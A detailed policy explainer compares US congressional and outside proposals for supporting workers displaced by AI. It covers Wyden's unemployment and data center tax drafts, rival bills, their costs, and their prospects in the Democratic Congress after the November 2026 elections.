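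Wyden also introduced a bill on September 30 to ban data centers on public lands (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, 2026). In November he offered the ban as an amendment to a bipartisan bill on construction permits, but Republicans blocked a vote on it, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026). The ban would raise no money for workers, and any data center it prevented would pay no excise tax.

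## Competing bills and the prospects in Congress

Wyden is one of many lawmakers with a plan for people who lose work to AI. Members of Congress have introduced a series of bills, many of which would set up training programs, according to CBS News. Others would create public jobs, give Americans shares in AI companies or collect better data on layoffs.

| Proposal | What sets it off | Who gets help | What it provides | Who pays |
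|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's two drafts | Unemployment; for transition wages, displacement by AI | Most unemployed people | Larger and longer benefits, income during retraining | Employers, the Treasury and data center operators |
| Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* | Job loss or a need for new skills | Workers, jobseekers and communities | Training, national service jobs, higher unemployment benefits | Companies that gain most from AI |
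| Greg Casar's token tax | Applies at once, with higher rates when unemployment rises above 5 percent | People who need work | Jobs in construction, child care and elder care | Large AI companies |
| Ayanna Pressley's job guarantee | A person asks for a job | Anyone who wants work | A locally run job at $25 an hour or more | The federal government |
| Bernie Sanders's AI wealth fund | Applies once, whatever happens to jobs | The public | Shares in AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
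| Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's training credit | An employer trains its staff | People who still have jobs | Courses in AI skills | Employers, with 30 percent from the Treasury |
| Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper's PREPARE Act | A mass layoff, for the disclosure rule | Nobody directly | Better data on AI and jobs | The Labor Department and employers who report |

Lawler and Banks are the only Republicans in the table. Their bills are among the cheapest, and neither would pay anything to unemployed people.

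### Kelly's trust fund

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced his bill in September 2026. It is the closest rival to Wyden's drafts because it also combines new taxes on industry with higher unemployment benefits. The companies that benefit most from AI would pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

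Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes supporters' descriptions of what this AI Horizon Fund would pay for. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, says it would help people change careers, start businesses or take national service jobs. Unemployment benefits would be large enough to support a worker's family in the meantime. Other supporters mention apprenticeships and paid work that leads to a credential.

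Sperling argues that national service could give experience to entry-level workers shut out of jobs by AI. That might help graduates who can't find a first job more than Wyden's jobseeker allowance, which would mainly give them time to search. But service jobs take longer to set up than weekly payments, because an organization has to find useful work and supervise the people doing it.

Kelly's bill would also settle a question that Wyden's announcement left open, since a trust fund would reserve the tax money for workers.

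Two national union leaders, Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, praised Kelly's bill. O'Brien's support could help with some Republicans, because he has worked with both parties and spoke at the 2024 Republican convention.

### Public jobs

Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, wants the government to employ people directly. He argued in The American Prospect (2026) that unemployment could reach the level of the Great Depression, about a quarter of the workforce, and that a "mass employment program" would be needed. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026.

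He introduced a bill last summer with Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, large AI companies would owe either 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is more. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes.

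Suppose a company takes in $8 billion from AI services and its tokens are worth $10 billion. The token tax would be $200 million and the revenue tax $240 million, so the company would owe the larger amount, $240 million. The token tax would be larger only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen at a company that gives most of its service away.

Those rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less, so companies would start paying even if AI never caused mass unemployment. The rates would rise with unemployment, bringing in more money when more people needed jobs. Wyden's fixed-rate tax might not do that in a recession. But the rates would rise whatever the cause of the unemployment, so an AI company would also pay more after a housing crash.

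The starting rates could support only a small program. If each public job cost $50,000 a year, a million jobs would cost $50 billion. A 3 percent tax would raise that much only if companies took in about $1.7 trillion a year from AI services, far more than they do now.

The United States last tried public employment on a large scale in the 1970s, under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, which paid for more than 700,000 jobs at its peak in 1978. Some local governments used the money for workers they would have hired anyway, so total employment rose by less than the number of subsidized jobs. Casar's program would need rules against this, especially in child care and elder care, where public and private employers already hire many people.

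Pressley, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, would go further. Her resolution calls for a federal job guarantee, with locally run jobs that pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Anyone who wants to work would qualify, so no one would have to decide whether AI caused a layoff.

A guaranteed job at $25 an hour would pay $1,000 for a 40-hour week, the same as the bookkeeper used to earn. Under Wyden's bill, the bookkeeper would get $750 a week in unemployment benefits but would have the whole week free to look for another job. The guaranteed job would also provide some recent experience, though probably not in bookkeeping.

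Wages would cost $52 billion a year for every million full-time workers. Close to half of American jobs pay less than $25 an hour, so many people who already have jobs might apply, and private employers would have to raise pay to keep them. Supporters may welcome that, but it would make the program more a general wage policy than a response to AI. A resolution only states a position, so Congress would have to pass a separate bill to create any jobs.

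### Shares in AI companies and credits for training

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has proposed the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Osmonbekov describes it as a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans part of those companies through shares. If AI made the companies far more valuable while employment fell, the public would gain along with the other owners.

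Shares are a poor substitute for insurance, though. A laid-off customer service agent needs rent money in the month after the layoff, and shares given to everyone would provide the agent no more than a neighbor who kept a job. The shares could also lose much of their value. The plan addresses who owns the gains from AI, so Congress would still need something like unemployment insurance.

A House bill from Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Lawler, a New York Republican, would help workers before they lose their jobs. It would give companies a tax credit for 30 percent of the cost of training employees in subjects such as machine learning and AI ethics, up to $2,500 per employee each year. A company would reach that limit by spending about $8,300 on an employee's training in a year.

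The employer would still pay at least 70 percent of the cost, so it would have a reason to avoid useless courses. But some companies would claim the credit for training they had already planned, and a company that expects to replace its bookkeepers with software has little reason to train them.

### Bills to count the layoffs

Senator Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* in December 2025. Roll Call reported that the bill would let the Labor Department hire AI experts and require it to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The department would also track how people move between jobs affected by AI and assess which tasks software might take over. Companies could volunteer data on their use of AI, but they would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

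Osmonbekov describes the test more narrowly, as whether AI was a "substantial factor". In the example of the call center that laid off 36 agents, 16 of them because of software, the company would have to report under the broad wording that AI played a part. Its lawyers could argue under the narrow wording that weak sales were the real cause.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a stricter reporting rule in November 2025. Their *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Labor Department every quarter on jobs lost to AI and positions left unfilled because of it. The number of unfilled positions may be more useful, since payroll records suggest that AI has mostly reduced hiring.

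In the House, Jacobs co-sponsored a similar disclosure bill for large employers and federal agencies. Foushee and Casar want the Government Accountability Office to study the jobs that AI creates, eliminates or changes.

New York's experience suggests that disclosure alone won't produce reliable numbers. In March 2025 the state added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if AI or automation contributed to the layoffs. In the first few months, employers filed hundreds of notices and none ticked it. Some may have had nothing to report, but others may have preferred not to mention AI.

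At a Senate hearing on July 29, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, recommended standard definitions so that researchers could make consistent comparisons. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, another witness, proposed adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already send to the states.

Palagashvili's idea could also help Wyden. States would need records like these to offer transition wages by occupation, and could also use them to check a claimant's account of the old job. A bill that Republicans support as a way to gather evidence might therefore build part of the system that a larger retraining program needs.

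### Plans from outside Congress

Litan, an economist writing for the Brookings Institution, proposes transition insurance as a new way to protect workers from disruption by AI, and sets out its costs. In 2001, he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed a related idea, wage insurance, which would pay displaced workers half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 a year for up to two years.

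Insurance of this kind can be fairly cheap under the 2001 design. Suppose AI displaced 1.5 million people a year, far more than anyone has measured, and each took a job paying $200 a week less. The program would pay each person $100 a week, or $5,200 a year. With two years' worth of displaced workers in the program at once, it would cost about $15.6 billion a year, less than the $24 billion a year that Wyden's higher regular benefits might add in ordinary times.

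The cost is low partly because people who can't find a job get nothing, so wage insurance has to work alongside unemployment benefits.

Third Way, a center-left think tank, would combine the two. It recommends a national baseline for unemployment benefits, wider eligibility and automatic triggers, which all resemble parts of the workers bill. It would also add federal wage insurance for displaced workers above a certain age and update the rules for taxing employers. Neither appears in the section headings of Wyden's bill.

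*Resilient by Design* proposes different help depending on how much damage AI does. If unemployment rises only briefly, "AI Adjustment Insurance" would lengthen benefits and offer retraining and wage insurance to people displaced by AI. If joblessness becomes widespread and lasting, the emphasis would shift to a guaranteed income, and people would face less pressure to find work. This approach is sensible, because requiring five job applications a week does little good when jobs are scarce. But the insurance would still depend on showing that AI displaced someone, and Congress would have to agree on when a slump had become permanent.

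The most unusual plan, from Hertel-Fernandez's *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), would have labor unions administer unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions in Denmark, Sweden and Finland already help run unemployment insurance, which gives workers a reason to join them. A union might know more than a state office about which employers are hiring. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most claimants would have to rely on an organization they had never dealt with. Republicans would also see the plan as a subsidy for unions, and strengthening unions is one of its stated aims.

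### The case for growth, training and better evidence

The White House set out its general position in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, more than a year before Wyden released his drafts. It promised a "worker-first AI agenda" and expected AI to raise productivity and create new industries. It also acknowledged that workers would need help adapting, and told the Labor Department to use existing money for rapid retraining and to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The PREPARE Act would put that hub into law.

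Banks argues for gathering evidence first. He told the July hearing that labor statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing" and that better data was a first step toward helping workers master the skills they need. Hickenlooper, his Democratic partner on the bill, agreed that good policy starts with good data. He was also working on a bill for regional training partnerships.

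Waiting for evidence makes the most sense for transition wages, because Congress could easily set up a retraining program for the wrong occupations. It makes less sense for replacing the states' computer systems, which takes years and would be useful however AI affects jobs. The downside of waiting also depends on how long the evidence takes to arrive. Banks and Hickenlooper were still asking colleagues to support their bill seven months after Banks introduced it.

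Some conservatives reject new programs altogether. Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute argue that past efforts to help workers change jobs "have done little to benefit those making the transition". They also warn that such safety nets could idle millions of workers. They were writing about proposals for AI in general, including a guaranteed minimum income, not about Wyden's drafts.

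Their criticism of past programs is partly right, since the evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance is mixed, but it doesn't hold for the sector programs that trained people for jobs that employers were trying to fill. The warning about idle workers applies more to a guaranteed income than to unemployment insurance, which requires claimants to look for work.

Not all Republicans share the White House's optimism. Hawley has argued that AI is already replacing American workers, and his work with Warner suggests that a few Republicans might support doing more than collecting better statistics. But taxing companies to pay for layoffs would go much further than requiring companies to report them.

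### Reactions to Wyden's drafts

The three groups that endorsed the workers bill when Wyden released it all favor a stronger safety net, so their support was predictable. Newsweek also asked two financial commentators for their views. Michael Ryan said that income during retraining could keep families from draining their retirement savings, taking on debt or accepting a much worse job out of desperation. Kevin Thompson, who runs the investment firm 9i Capital Group, said that taxing data centers could help displaced workers pay for further education, but cautioned that many claims about AI's effect on productivity are still anecdotal. Neither man represents an industry or a party, so their comments are little guide to the bill's political support.

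Business groups and tax specialists have criticized the data center tax in more detail, but they were often responding to the August white paper. The October draft text may resolve some of their complaints, particularly those about undefined terms, but it can't resolve the broader objection that Congress should not single out one industry.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, set out its agenda on November 10. Its top priorities were a bill to make it easier to form unions and a higher minimum wage (Gruenberg, 2026, *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress*). On AI, its president, Liz Shuler, wanted humans to be in control, with "No robot bosses. No spying bosses," and workers to share in the wealth that AI creates. Wyden's tax could serve the last aim, but Shuler was describing general goals, not judging his drafts.

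Shuler also talked with a lawmaker about extending labor law to gig and domestic workers. A union campaign for that change would give app companies more reason to fight the test of employee status in the workers bill.

Nearly 80 percent of Americans in the October AP-NORC poll called protecting workers extremely or very important. That figure doesn't show whether they would support Wyden's benefits, Banks's data collection or a job guarantee, or how many would accept higher taxes or slower growth in exchange for protection.

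### From ranking member to chairman

When Wyden published his drafts, Republicans controlled both chambers, and Mike Crapo of Idaho, the Finance Committee's chairman, decided which bills the committee considered. Blake wrote in October that the bill was unlikely to advance in a Republican-controlled committee.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 3 elections, and an early count gave them 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two independents, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026) reported that Wyden is set to become chairman when the new Congress opens on January 3, 2027. He could then hold hearings on the workers bill and bring it to a committee vote.

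The election also removed two of the three Republican sponsors of the PREPARE Act, the bipartisan data bill. Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas lost their seats, leaving only Banks, so Hickenlooper has to find new Republican partners. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who had introduced a smaller unemployment insurance reform with Wyden in 2021, so Wyden gains an ally.

Until January, Republicans still run Congress, which is how they could block Wyden's amendment on public lands in November, as Common Dreams reported.

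Both parties worry about data centers. The House voted overwhelmingly to make state regulators consider charging data centers for the full cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). But lawmakers had no obvious next step. Republicans who want to protect households from higher electricity bills may still oppose a federal tax whose proceeds go to unemployed people.

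### Sixty votes or a simple majority

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. With 53 seats, Democrats would need at least seven Republicans. The full workers bill is unlikely to get them, since no Republican has co-sponsored any version of it.

Budget reconciliation is a way around the 60-vote rule. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that requires certain committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The committees then write a bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Democrats used this process in March 2021 to extend the pandemic unemployment programs without any Republican votes.

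The Senate limits what a bill passed by this easier vote can contain. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is only incidental to its real purpose. The Senate's parliamentarian, its adviser on the rules, judges these disputes. The bill also can't increase deficits after the period the budget covers, usually ten years. Waiving either limit takes 60 votes.

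The table gives a rough assessment of how the main parts of Wyden's drafts might fare.

| Provision | Chance of qualifying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Excise tax and the end of data center tax breaks | Very good | They directly change federal revenue |
| Extended benefits, jobseeker allowance and transition wages | Good, but they need long-term funding or an end date | The federal government would pay for them |
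| 26-week minimum and 75 percent formula | Uncertain | They change spending but work through orders to the states |
| National test of employee status | Poor | Its main purpose is to change who counts as an employee |

The state benefit rules have a better chance of qualifying for reconciliation than they might seem to, because states keep their unemployment funds at the Treasury and the federal budget counts their benefits as spending and their payroll taxes as revenue. There is also a precedent for changing eligibility through reconciliation. Republicans used it in July 2025 to stop states from paying benefits to people who had earned $1 million or more.

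But a large budget effect isn't always enough. In February 2021 the parliamentarian ruled that Democrats couldn't include a $15 minimum wage in their pandemic bill, although it would have changed federal spending by billions of dollars. Opponents of the employee test could argue that the same reasoning applies to gig workers.

The data center taxes would probably raise far too little to pay for the jobseeker allowance. Under the limit on later deficits, Wyden would then have to find another permanent tax or let the allowance expire within ten years. If it expired, unemployed people would again depend on Congress to renew their benefits on time, which is what he set out to avoid.

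### The president's veto

The president can still veto a bill passed through reconciliation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the early count, Democrats would need 14 Republican senators and 70 Republican representatives to join them. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so the workers bill can become law before then only if he signs it or many Republicans vote to override his veto.

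Chuck Schumer, a co-sponsor of the workers bill and the incoming majority leader, presented his agenda on December 7. "Trump is unlikely to go along with these ideas," he said of his longer-term plans (Rainey, 2026, *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda*). He wanted to have those plans ready to pass under a Democratic president in 2029, and said Democrats would use every tool they had, including reconciliation.

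His plans for the first 100 days focus on the cost of living and include a higher minimum wage, lower tariffs and the reversal of Medicaid cuts. AI regulation tops a list of harder subjects for later in 2027. Wyden's November 4 agenda for the committee also focused on affordability, along with oversight of corporations (Elmer, 2026, *Sen. Wyden outlines Democratic Finance Committee agenda for upcoming Congress*). The Medicaid and health insurance bills would also compete with the workers bill for the committee's time and for any new tax revenue.

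If Congress acted late, the draft's January 2028 deadline for the states would be unworkable, because many legislatures finish their work by June. The regular session in Texas ends around the start of June 2027, and the next one begins in January 2029. If Congress passed the bill in the fall of 2027, the governor would have to call a special session within weeks, or Texas employers could lose their federal tax credit. Wyden would need to move the deadline back by at least a year, and probably two.

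A smaller bill could pass sooner. Wyden and Crapo have worked together on preventing fraud and making the system easier to use, and Banks's data collection costs little. A bill combining these measures would leave weekly benefits unchanged, but it could prepare states to pay larger ones later. Democrats could also try to attach a modest change in benefits to a spending bill that Trump wants to sign.

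A recession would improve the odds more than any of this. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the CARES Act, which added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and Trump signed it. Republicans who oppose a permanent increase in benefits might well vote for a temporary one if unemployment rose quickly. But Congress would again be writing the rules during a crisis, and the states would have to carry them out with their existing computer systems.
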